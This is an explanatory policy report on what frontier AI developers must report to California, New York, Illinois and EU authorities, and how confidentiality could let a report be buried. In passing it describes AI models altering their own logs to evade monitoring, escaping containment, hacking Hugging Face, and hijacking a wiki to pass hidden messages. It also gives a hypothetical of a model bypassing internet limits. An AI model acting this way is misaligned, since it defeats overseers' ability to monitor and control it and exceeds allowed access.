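# Confidential AI Safety Reports and the Visibility of Collusion Between Developers and Governments

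## What must AI developers report to governments, and how could a report be buried?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They can write software and carry out long tasks over the internet with little supervision. Until 2026, the companies that build them in the United States largely decided for themselves what to tell governments about their dangers. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, checked what five developers had promised to report. Anthropic had committed to notifying a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the second level on its own scale. Google DeepMind aimed to tell authorities about models that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of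 the five companies.

Legislators have since turned part of this into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union has its AI Act. The California and New York laws cover frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that also have yearly revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers. Both laws address catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident.

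Most of what developers tell agencies under these laws stays confidential, so if an agency received an alarming report and did nothing, no one else might find out. Whether they would depends first on which document contained the warning.

### Four kinds of document

Developers publish some of their safety paperwork. A frontier AI framework describes how a company tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. A model report comes out with each new model and, for large developers, summarises the risk assessments. In California and New York, developers post both documents on their websites. In the EU, they send them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and the public gets at most a summary. People outside government can check whether a company has done what it said in a published document, but they can't do this with a confidential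 filing. For example, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by a watchdog, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had committed to publishing certain risk assessments and had not done so.

California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. These cover certain deaths, injuries and large-scale harms, as well as cases where a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Developers in California have 15 days to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours to report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. In the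 EU, where the nearest term is "serious incident", reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities.

A report under the EU's Code of Practice would give an official much more to act on than a report in California. California's form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Developers can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories report the chain of events, the harm and a root-cause analysis, with updates every four weeks until the matter is resolved.

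Internal-use risk summaries cover models that a company uses itself, sometimes long before release. The public has no model report to read before release, so the summary may be the only account of the risks to leave the company. Large frontier developers send one every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, to Cal OES in California and to the new office in New York. The EU has no separate periodic document of this kind.

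Employee reports come from people who think their company is endangering the public or breaking the law. In California, these employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to correct the problem. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow scope to late amendments. The RAISE Act has no section on employee reports, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists among the main differences between the two laws. In the EU, employees can report to the AI Office or national authorities.

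### Public-records law, exemptions and trade secrets

A public-records law lets anyone request documents that a government holds. Examples include the US federal Freedom of Information Act, New York's Freedom of Information Law, and the EU's Regulation 1049/2001. California's Public Records Act requires agencies to open their records to inspection and make them promptly available to any person, according to an official digest reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018).

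An exemption is a rule that allows or requires an agency to refuse requests for a class of documents, such as police investigation files. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, California's general exemption lets an agency withhold a record only when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. A requester can argue about that balance. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt all incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from the public-records laws without any such weighing.

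Trade secrets are a common ground for secrecy. A trade secret is business information, such as the recipe for training a model, that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes steps to protect. When only part of a document is sensitive, it is usually redacted, which means removing the sensitive passages before publishing the document or handing it over. Readers can see that a redacted document is missing something, but exempting a whole class of documents from disclosure can hide that a document existed.

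Suppose a reporter asks Cal OES for every critical safety incident report it has received. According to the law firm LCW's *AB 370* (2025), the agency has ten days to tell the reporter whether it holds records it can disclose, and to give its reasons. It can answer that SB 53 exempts such reports, and the reporter could not tell from that answer whether it had received any. For hazardous-material spills, by contrast, Cal OES's *Public Records Act Request* page directs the public to a searchable database.

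### One report, from discovery to the file

A hypothetical case shows where a report could be buried. A large frontier developer in San Francisco has been using an unreleased model to write code inside the company.

1. On March 1 a safety engineer finds that the model has been altering the logs of its own activity. Nobody was testing it for that. A handful of employees know. An outsider could learn of it from one of them, or from a victim if the model had broken into another organisation's systems, which in this story it has not.

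2. Managers and lawyers decide whether this is a critical safety incident. Deceiving the monitors counts only if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could differ on that. If the company decides that it does not, it files nothing. The engineer can still go to the Attorney General with SB 53's protection. A colleague from the sales team who overheard the story would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

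3. By March 16 the company files its report through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes as confidential. Had there been an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority, and a second public body would know.

4. An official at Cal OES reads the report. SB 53 obliges the agency to review it and prescribes nothing further. The agency may send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. It may also leave it in the file. If it forwards the report, the circle widens, though still only within government.

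5. At the end of the quarter the company's internal-use risk summary arrives, with a paragraph on the episode. Only staff with a specific need to know may open it, so no outsider learns anything here.

6. In the summer a reporter hears a rumour and files a request, which the agency refuses. The reporter may still get the story from a person.

7. The next January Cal OES produces its aggregated report, a yearly summary for the Legislature and the Governor with names and identifying details removed. A legislator might read that one model interfered with its developer's monitoring. Cal OES owes its first such report from January 2027, and New York's office follows in January 2028, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out.

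8. If the company eventually releases the model, it must publish a model report with a summary of its risk assessments. A careful reader might find a trace of the episode there, unless the company has redacted it.

Nearly every way a buried report could be discovered depends on someone choosing to speak or forward a file. The law requires the aggregated report and the model report, but neither has to include what the agency did.

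### Buried reports, collusion and the four explanations for silence

If nothing more happens after step 4, the report may be buried. A buried report is an alarming report that an agency received and neither acted on nor passed to anyone who could. The law's purpose provides a fair standard for judging whether an agency acted. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill describes incident reporting as a way to ensure that severe events "are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". By that standard, an agency has acted on a report if it looks into it and concludes, for reasons it could defend, that the danger is small, but not if it merely logs the report. Failing to file a report at all is a separate wrong, committed by the company.

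Collusion is narrower than burying a report because it requires an understanding between a developer and officials that the report will have no consequences, to the benefit of both. They can collude without a bribe or a written agreement. For example, officials might drop a matter because they expect investment or early access to a model, and the company knows that this is the bargain. An official who holds back a report in the hope of a job at the company has buried it and has a conflict of interest, but has not colluded if the company doesn't know what the official is doing.

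When an agency says nothing about an alarming report, there are broadly four explanations.

A government that doesn't act on a report may have judged the risk low or decided that the law doesn't cover the event. After OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California publicly said that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The threshold may be badly drawn, but officials could still have applied it honestly.

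The agency may have lacked the staff or expertise to understand the report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, still lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the design choices facing California, ten months after the law took effect. Few people can do the triage, and developers want them too. The study's contributor notes show that one contributor has since moved to Cal OES, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. These moves suggest that an emergency-services agency may find it hard to keep such people, though they are no sign of wrongdoing. A lack of legal power can look much the same as a lack of staff, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no authority to make a developer switch a model off.

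An agency that appears to be doing nothing may be acting quietly. If it has learned of a security hole, it has good reason to get it fixed before anyone publicizes it, and investigators seldom announce what they are looking at. Sometimes the work becomes public later, as with the subpoena reported in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Before a subpoena, the public cannot tell whether an inquiry is under way.

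Or it has colluded.

Only the second and fourth explanations leave a report buried, and only the fourth involves a bargain, but all four look alike from outside. In each case the agency makes no announcement and refuses requests for the report, and the yearly summary contains at most one unnamed incident. The documents that would distinguish them stay inside the agency: a reasoned assessment, an unread attachment, a letter demanding a fix, or an improper message. Because the agency's silence fits all four explanations, it gives a suspicious outsider little evidence for any one of them. An honest agency also can't show that it did its job unless it discloses the file.

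### Why a government might prefer silence

No government is publicly known to have kept quiet about an AI report for its own gain, but the possible motives are easy to see. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) states that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. Such companies bring a state jobs, tax revenue and prestige. A national government may also want their models for its military and intelligence services, and may fear that public alarm would slow domestic developers while those in a rival country continued. Officials who have praised or bought a company's product also have reasons not to publicize its failures.

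There are also good reasons to doubt that a government would bury a report. A catastrophe would harm its own residents, and officials who had ignored a warning would be in serious trouble if that became public. California, for one, does not seem to want to shield its companies from all regulation. In November 2026 it recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and a power to order emergency shutdowns. This followed what the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

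That is decent evidence against a general wish for silence, but weaker evidence of how officials would treat a single confidential report. New rules are public, and a governor can take credit for them. An official who acts on a confidential report faces the company's objections immediately, and if the action works, hardly anyone will ever know there was a danger.

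## What do the state laws keep secret, and from whom?

New York and Illinois took much of the wording of their frontier-AI laws from California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws amount to a national standard in practice because developers will run the same models in those states and everywhere else. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But developers share incident reports and internal-use risk summaries mostly with a state agency rather than the public. The laws differ in a few clauses about what the agency must do with a report and whom it may tell, which affect how many officials would have to keep quiet for a report to stay secret.

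### Redactions in published documents

SB 53 lets a developer redact its frontier AI framework and its model reports to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other laws (section 22757.12(f), in AGORA's copy of the Act). The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

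Suppose a company tests whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and publishes the score without the test questions. It would have to say that it removed the questions to protect public safety. A reader could then judge whether that reason was plausible.

No official approves the redaction, though, and SB 53 gives no agency a right to read the original on request. The five-year rule only ensures that the original still exists if an investigator obtains a subpoena. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let California's Attorney General see an unredacted audit report on request, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have given that state's attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE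 Act)*. The final version contains no such right.

### Confidential filings in California

The need-to-know rule in section 22757.13(b) limits which Cal OES staff may read internal-use risk summaries. The rule applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", a broader category than the summaries. Developers indicate on California's incident form whether the incident involved internal use. If they answer yes, the incident report arguably falls under the rule too.

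There are good reasons for such a rule, since the models may be unreleased and their weaknesses unrepaired, and a leaked summary could help a thief or a foreign intelligence service. But the rule also reduces the number of colleagues who could notice that nobody had followed up on a warning. If only two analysts and their supervisor can open a file, no one else in the agency could object to its neglect.

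Section 22757.13(f) exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employee reports from the Public Records Act. The exemption has no end date, so it would still apply in 2046 to a report filed in 2026, even if the developer had fixed the fault, withdrawn the model and described the incident in a blog post.

The exemption applies to the reports but does not mention the records that Cal OES creates when it handles them, such as a log of arrivals, a memo assessing the danger, or an email asking the developer for details. A member of the public could request those records. Cal OES might refuse under California's general exemption, but the requester could then dispute whether secrecy served the public. The agency could also redact anything that repeated a report's contents. A court might read the exemption for reports more broadly, but on a plain reading, requesting these records is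 the best option for someone who suspects that a report was buried, because the records would show whether anyone had looked into it.

The exemption frees Cal OES from the duty to release incident reports. Nothing in the section stops the agency from publishing them voluntarily, although other laws on trade secrets might. If Cal OES doesn't disclose an incident, that is therefore partly its own choice. It has much less choice about internal-use risk summaries because of the need-to-know rule.

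### The Legislature's justification

California's constitution gives the public a right of access to officials' writings, and the Legislature must explain any law that limits that right. It did so in section 6 of SB 53, finding that all three kinds of document might include details whose release would endanger the public or interfere with handling an incident.

A report that explains how a model got past its developer's monitoring might help someone get another model past monitoring. Early publicity could also alert an attacker who still has access to a company's systems.

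But the finding is that the documents *may* contain such information, while the exemption covers every document. The concern about compromising a response also fades once the response is over. Trade secrets do not appear in the finding, although SB 53 protects them in its rules on redaction, on forwarding reports and on the aggregated report. The stated reasons therefore support keeping some passages secret for some time, but are a weaker basis for keeping everything secret permanently.

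A defender of the law could answer that the public was never supposed to check these filings. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach of SB 53 as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. The approach mainly produces evidence for future policy, which policymakers can use without the public seeing each report. This design is coherent if the agency does its part, but outsiders have little means of checking whether it does.

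### What California officials must do and may do

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review each developer's incident report but doesn't define "review" or set a deadline for it. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the agency "may" review those reports, so it can lawfully ignore a warning from a victim or an outside researcher.

The Act does not require anyone to review internal-use risk summaries. Cal OES must provide a channel for submitting them and protect the ones it receives. Someone there probably reads them, but the agency could leave a year of summaries unopened without breaching these provisions. A developer can also set its own reasonable schedule for submitting them by notifying Cal OES in writing.

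After the review, Cal OES does not have to acknowledge the report, question the developer, investigate or record a conclusion. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. A California developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended report, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no explicit power to demand one. An official who wanted to act could have only a few sentences and whatever else the company was willing to provide.

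The Legislature did expect the government to use the reports. It wrote in its opening findings that incident reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous capabilities. Courts can use findings like this to interpret a law, but the findings don't oblige an official to do anything. The Act's penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, not to an agency that neglects a report.

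The Attorney General and Cal OES may both forward incident reports and employee reports. When they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the Act does not require them to consider the risks of withholding a report. If a forwarded report leaks, critics can accuse the official who forwarded it of ignoring the risks of disclosure. A cautious official would therefore lean towards not forwarding reports, even without any wish to help the developer.

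Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, but developers send their incident reports to Cal OES, and the Act doesn't require anyone to send the Attorney General a copy. Suppose a company discovers an incident on March 1 and reports it on May 1, missing the 15-day deadline. The clearest evidence of the violation would be in Cal OES's files, and the Attorney General might never learn of it unless Cal OES shared the report. Sending the report to both offices would have made collusion harder, because they answer to different people: the Governor appoints the director of Cal OES, and voters elect the Attorney General.

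The list of documents that Cal OES may forward does not include internal-use risk summaries. It isn't clear whether the omission bans forwarding them. A law that lists what officials may forward arguably excludes everything else, especially when a need-to-know rule covers the omitted documents. But one could also argue that a governor's adviser might have a need to know, and that an agency doesn't usually need a statute's permission to brief the governor who runs it. A careful official would probably treat the omission as a ban.

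Suppose a summary shows that a model used only inside the company got around limits on its internet access three times in one quarter. Nobody was hurt, and the model had not deceived its developer, so none of the episodes was a critical safety incident. An analyst at Cal OES finds the pattern alarming. Under the stricter reading, the analyst can tell a supervisor with clearance but can't send the summary to the Legislature or to a state agency with more expertise.

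Cal OES's yearly aggregated report to the Legislature and the Governor covers only the critical safety incidents that the agency "reviewed" since the previous report. It would therefore omit any developer's report that staff had not reached and any public tip that they chose not to read. A legislator who read that there were four incidents could not tell how many reports Cal OES had received.

The Act does not require Cal OES to state what it did about the four, how long it took, or whether it told anyone. Internal-use risk summaries need not appear at all. The Attorney General must produce a separate yearly report on employee reports, with similar limits.

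Very few companies train models above the law's threshold, which makes anonymity difficult. If Cal OES reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any detail could identify the developer, so the agency might reasonably describe the incident in one vague sentence. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The same officials whose conduct a legislator might want to check decide what to leave out. They may include more than the minimum, such as a count of reports received and actions taken, and the first report will show whether they do.

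### New York

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's law allows 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul had wanted to bring the act close to California's text and had also proposed 15 days, but legislators held out for some changes. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the shorter deadline as a significant reversal. Hochul signed the amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't wait until it is certain.

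The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives the reports. It must review developers' incident reports but, again, has no duty to respond to them. New York's legislators also reused California's finding about the value of reporting, but cut the words about assessing and responding. In their version, reporting enables the government to "monitor effectively".

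DIGIT has more freedom than California's officials to share what it receives. It may send both incident reports and internal-use risk summaries to "other governmental entities", while California limits sharing to a short list of recipients. When deciding whether to share, DIGIT can consider how severe the incident was, whether the risk is continuing and whether other agencies need to coordinate. It "may" also consider trade secrets and security, which California's officials must strongly consider. DIGIT must also consider sending reports and summaries to the state's Attorney General, who enforces the Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November. In New York, the analyst with the alarming summary would have a clear legal route to that unit, but no obligation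 to use it.

This wider sharing doesn't directly benefit the public. Any report that DIGIT sends to another government body stays exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. Otherwise, a journalist refused by DIGIT might have asked the Attorney General's office for the report. The exemption applies only to New York's own records law, so another state's rules would determine whether its copy could be released. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would increase the number of governments that had to stay silent to keep a report hidden.

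The exemption also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421 of the General Business Law, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption doesn't apply to them, but the argument would probably fail because courts often correct such mistakes when the legislature's intent is obvious.

In its aggregated report, DIGIT must also include any recommended changes to the law and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That leaves room for an account of its own actions, but doesn't require one. The report goes to nine people:

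- the governor
- the majority and minority leaders of the two chambers
- the chair and ranking member of one technology committee in each chamber

A ranking member is normally the senior member from the minority party, so four of the nine would usually come from the minority. Those four have the most to gain from exposing a failure by a governor from the majority party. California's report goes to its whole Legislature, so minority members can also read it. In both states, minority members would receive enough information to raise a question, but they would need more to answer it.

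Section 1429 may be New York's most promising provision. It lets DIGIT write regulations and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information about what happened after an incident. DIGIT could potentially make developers publish follow-up information without a new law. Under SB 53, by contrast, Cal OES can make regulations only to recognize equivalent federal rules. It is doubtful that DIGIT will use its power soon, because it was still being set up in late 2026. It made its first full-time hire that September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

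### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 and is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to send each incident report within 72 hours to the Attorney General, whom voters elect, and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, whose director the governor appoints. Both offices must review the report, and either may forward it to the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency.

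This is the three laws' strongest protection against collusion. A developer colluding with the emergency agency would still have to worry about an enforcement office with its own leadership and its own reasons to bring a case. The protection is less effective against neglect, because each office might assume the other was handling the matter.

Illinois's rules for internal-use risk summaries are closer to California's. Developers send the summaries to the emergency agency, and a need-to-know rule covers staff at both the agency and the Attorney General's office, which suggests that legislators expected the Attorney General's staff to have some access. But the forwarding provision covers only incident reports, not the summaries or employee reports.

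**Audits.** From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, along with other material reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It keeps the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

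An outsider who has seen the originals can catch a company that uses redactions to hide an embarrassment, but the developer only has to give the emergency agency and the Attorney General the redacted report. Even if they ask for access, the law provides for a version with redactions. The required audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, model reports and internal-use risk summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, but an auditor might still examine incidents because a framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to them. Nobody audits the emergency agency, so a developer that reported everything faithfully would receive a clean audit even if officials ignored its reports.

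Illinois exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employee reports from its Freedom of Information Act. It also exempts the unredacted audit report and an auditor's notes, work papers and "derivative documents" if the state obtains them. Legislators wrote no similar exemption for officials' paperwork, which supports the view that the agencies' own memos and logs remain open to requests under the ordinary rules. Like New York's law, the Illinois Act contains a wrong cross-reference. It cites section 30 for employee reports, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

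The first Illinois aggregated report is due to the General Assembly and the Governor by January 1, 2029, and must cover the same subjects as New York's. If a developer reported an incident in February 2027, almost two years could pass before legislators received even an anonymous reference to it.

### Blanket exemptions and ordinary trade-secret exemptions

Under an ordinary trade-secret exemption, an agency has to examine a requested document. It can withhold only the passages it can show are trade secrets and must release the rest. If the requester sues, a judge can check the agency's reasoning.

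On California's incident form, a developer could plausibly claim a trade secret in parts of its description of the incident, and perhaps in its explanation of why the incident qualifies. It would struggle to claim one in the date or in the yes-or-no answer about internal use. With only an ordinary trade-secret exemption, the public would probably learn at least that an incident had occurred, when, and whether it happened inside the company. Under the blanket exemption, Cal OES doesn't have to release any of this.

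Officials who must list each document they withhold can reveal useful information even if they release none. In a federal lawsuit over a White House AI framework, officials withheld all 30 records they had found but listed each one. The plaintiff learned from the list that a seven-page framework dated July 31, 2026 existed, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). A similar list of incident reports would let a legislator ask what an agency had done about a particular report.

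SB 53 already requires this kind of explanation from companies. A developer that redacts part of a model report must describe and justify the redaction, whereas Cal OES can withhold an entire incident report by citing the exemption.

There is still a reasonable case for the blanket rule. Reviewing documents one at a time takes expertise that a new office may not have, and an official who mistakenly releases a method for defeating a model's safeguards can't take it back. Even a seemingly harmless detail, such as a date, could reveal which company filed a report if its service went down that day. Developers may also write more candidly if they know that competitors and journalists won't read the result. That last argument is weaker than it would be for a voluntary scheme, because the law requires developers to report and penalizes large ones that don't. It still has some force, since the developer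 decides how much to put in a "short and plain statement".

These arguments are most convincing in the first weeks after an incident, when the fault may still be unfixed and the facts uncertain. They are least convincing when the information withheld is only a date, or a report on a model the company retired years ago. None of the three exemptions distinguishes between these cases.

### Who may see each document

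The table shows only access under the three laws themselves, not access through subpoenas or leaks. "May forward" means officials can choose to send the document on.

| Document | California (in force since January 2026) | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework and model report | Public, with the developer's redactions | Public, with the developer's redactions | Public, with the developer's redactions (framework from 2028); auditors can see the originals |
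| Incident report | Cal OES, which may forward it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies | DIGIT, which may forward it to other government bodies and must consider sending it to the Attorney General | The emergency agency and the Attorney General, either of which may forward it to the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies |
| Internal-use risk summary | Staff with a specific need to know; no provision for forwarding | Authorized staff at DIGIT, which may forward it on the same terms as an incident report | Staff with a specific need to know at the emergency agency and the Attorney General's office; no provision for forwarding |
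| Employee report | The authority the employee chose; the Attorney General or Cal OES may forward it as with an incident report | No provision | The authority the employee chose; no provision for forwarding |
| Independent audit report | Not required | Not required | Full version: the developer and the auditor. Redacted version: state officials and the public, from 2028 |
| Aggregated report on incidents | The Legislature and the Governor, from 2027 | The governor and eight named legislative leaders and committee members, from 2028 | The General Assembly and the Governor, from 2029 |

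## What does European Union law keep secret?

The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but EU law has no such blanket exemption. Anyone living in the EU can ask the European Commission for a report that its AI Office holds. The Commission must give reasons if it refuses, and a court can annul the refusal, but the grounds for refusing are broad. A journalist asked for a comparable document in 2023, and the Commission still hadn't provided it more than two and a half years later.

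### From the developer to the AI Office

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an event is a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The San Francisco company whose unreleased model altered its own activity logs could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the event to Brussels, because the model had harmed nobody. TNW's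 *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 also begin only when a company places a model on the market. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, gives them, from the time they learn that their model was involved:

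- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

After the updates every four weeks, a final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, according to the Future of Life Institute. An official who ignored the first report would keep receiving new ones about the same incident, which would make the neglect harder to excuse as an oversight and leave more documents for an investigator to find.

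Under the chapter, signatories are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish any of these reports in full. Each company initially decides what is necessary, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Article 55 places duties on the developer but not on the AI Office. OpenAI filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to pass messages to one another. TNW noted that the filing did not oblige the Commission to take enforcement action.

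### Article 78 and confidentiality

Everything the AI Office obtains under Article 55 falls under the EU AI Act's *Article 78*, which has applied since August 2025, according to the dates in the Act's Article 113. Article 78 binds the Commission, national regulators, the bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. An outside expert whom the AI Office hired to assess an incident would have to keep quiet too. All of them must protect, in particular:

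- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The purpose of confidentiality, according to Recital 167 of the AI Act, is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Effective implementation of the Act is probably the listed ground for confidentiality that officials can stretch furthest, because they can argue that almost any disclosure would hamper some future investigation.

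Still, Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so it doesn't make every filing a permanent secret. The Commission has also been willing to say whether a filing exists, which Cal OES could refuse to tell a reporter. A spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a spokesperson said the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". But the Commission would not say when OpenAI sent the wiki report, and without the date outsiders can't judge whether the company was late.

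Article 78 also leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, though they are not required to. The Commission may likewise choose to give confidential information to regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, the AI Office and an American agency could compare what a company had told each of them, so a developer would need both to stay silent to keep that information secret.

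Article 78 also requires authorities to delete the data they have collected as soon as they no longer need it. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but it could also help someone suppress a report. An official who decided that a report needed no action could argue that the agency no longer needed it, although other EU rules on keeping records might prevent its deletion. Signatories of the Code keep their own incident records for at least five years, so an investigator might find the report at the company after the AI Office had deleted it.

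### Military and national security uses

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. If a defence ministry's targeting system malfunctioned, the Act would probably not require anyone to tell the AI Office, which would then have no report to release or withhold.

The exclusion applies to systems rather than models, and only to systems used exclusively for the excluded purposes. A developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has its ordinary duties for the public version. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law, and national security is likely to be hard to distinguish from public security in practice.

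### What the AI Office must disclose about its own work

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its powers include demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

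In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that AI companies had received requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to Bot Mutiny, reported that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. So the office reads what companies send and asks for more. But the lab incidents were already public, and officials have less reason to follow up on an incident the public hasn't heard of.

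Much of the AI Office's work happens in private. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, its main tool is the "technical compliance dialogue", a discussion with a company about how it follows the rules, and it uses formal powers when dialogue is not enough. A dialogue may fix a fault faster than a formal case would, but it leaves no public record.

The digital omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, left Article 78 unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does add three duties that would make a report harder to bury:

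- The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a company broke the rules or accepts binding commitments from one. It must also close a case by formal decision if it finds no violation, and on a plain reading it must publish that decision too.
- If a national regulator asks it to look into a suspected violation, it has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't.
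- It must promptly pass on the relevant information from incident reports about high-risk systems to the regulator in the country where the company or its representative is based.

These duties cover AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not the models themselves. The AI Office can therefore still receive an Article 55 report about a model and take no action, and it doesn't have to explain why to another authority. The rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

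### Requesting a report under Regulation 1049/2001

Any EU citizen, and any person or company based in the EU, can request documents from the Commission without giving a reason. A member of the European Parliament can use the same procedure. A journalist in California has no right to the documents, though the Commission may choose to release them.

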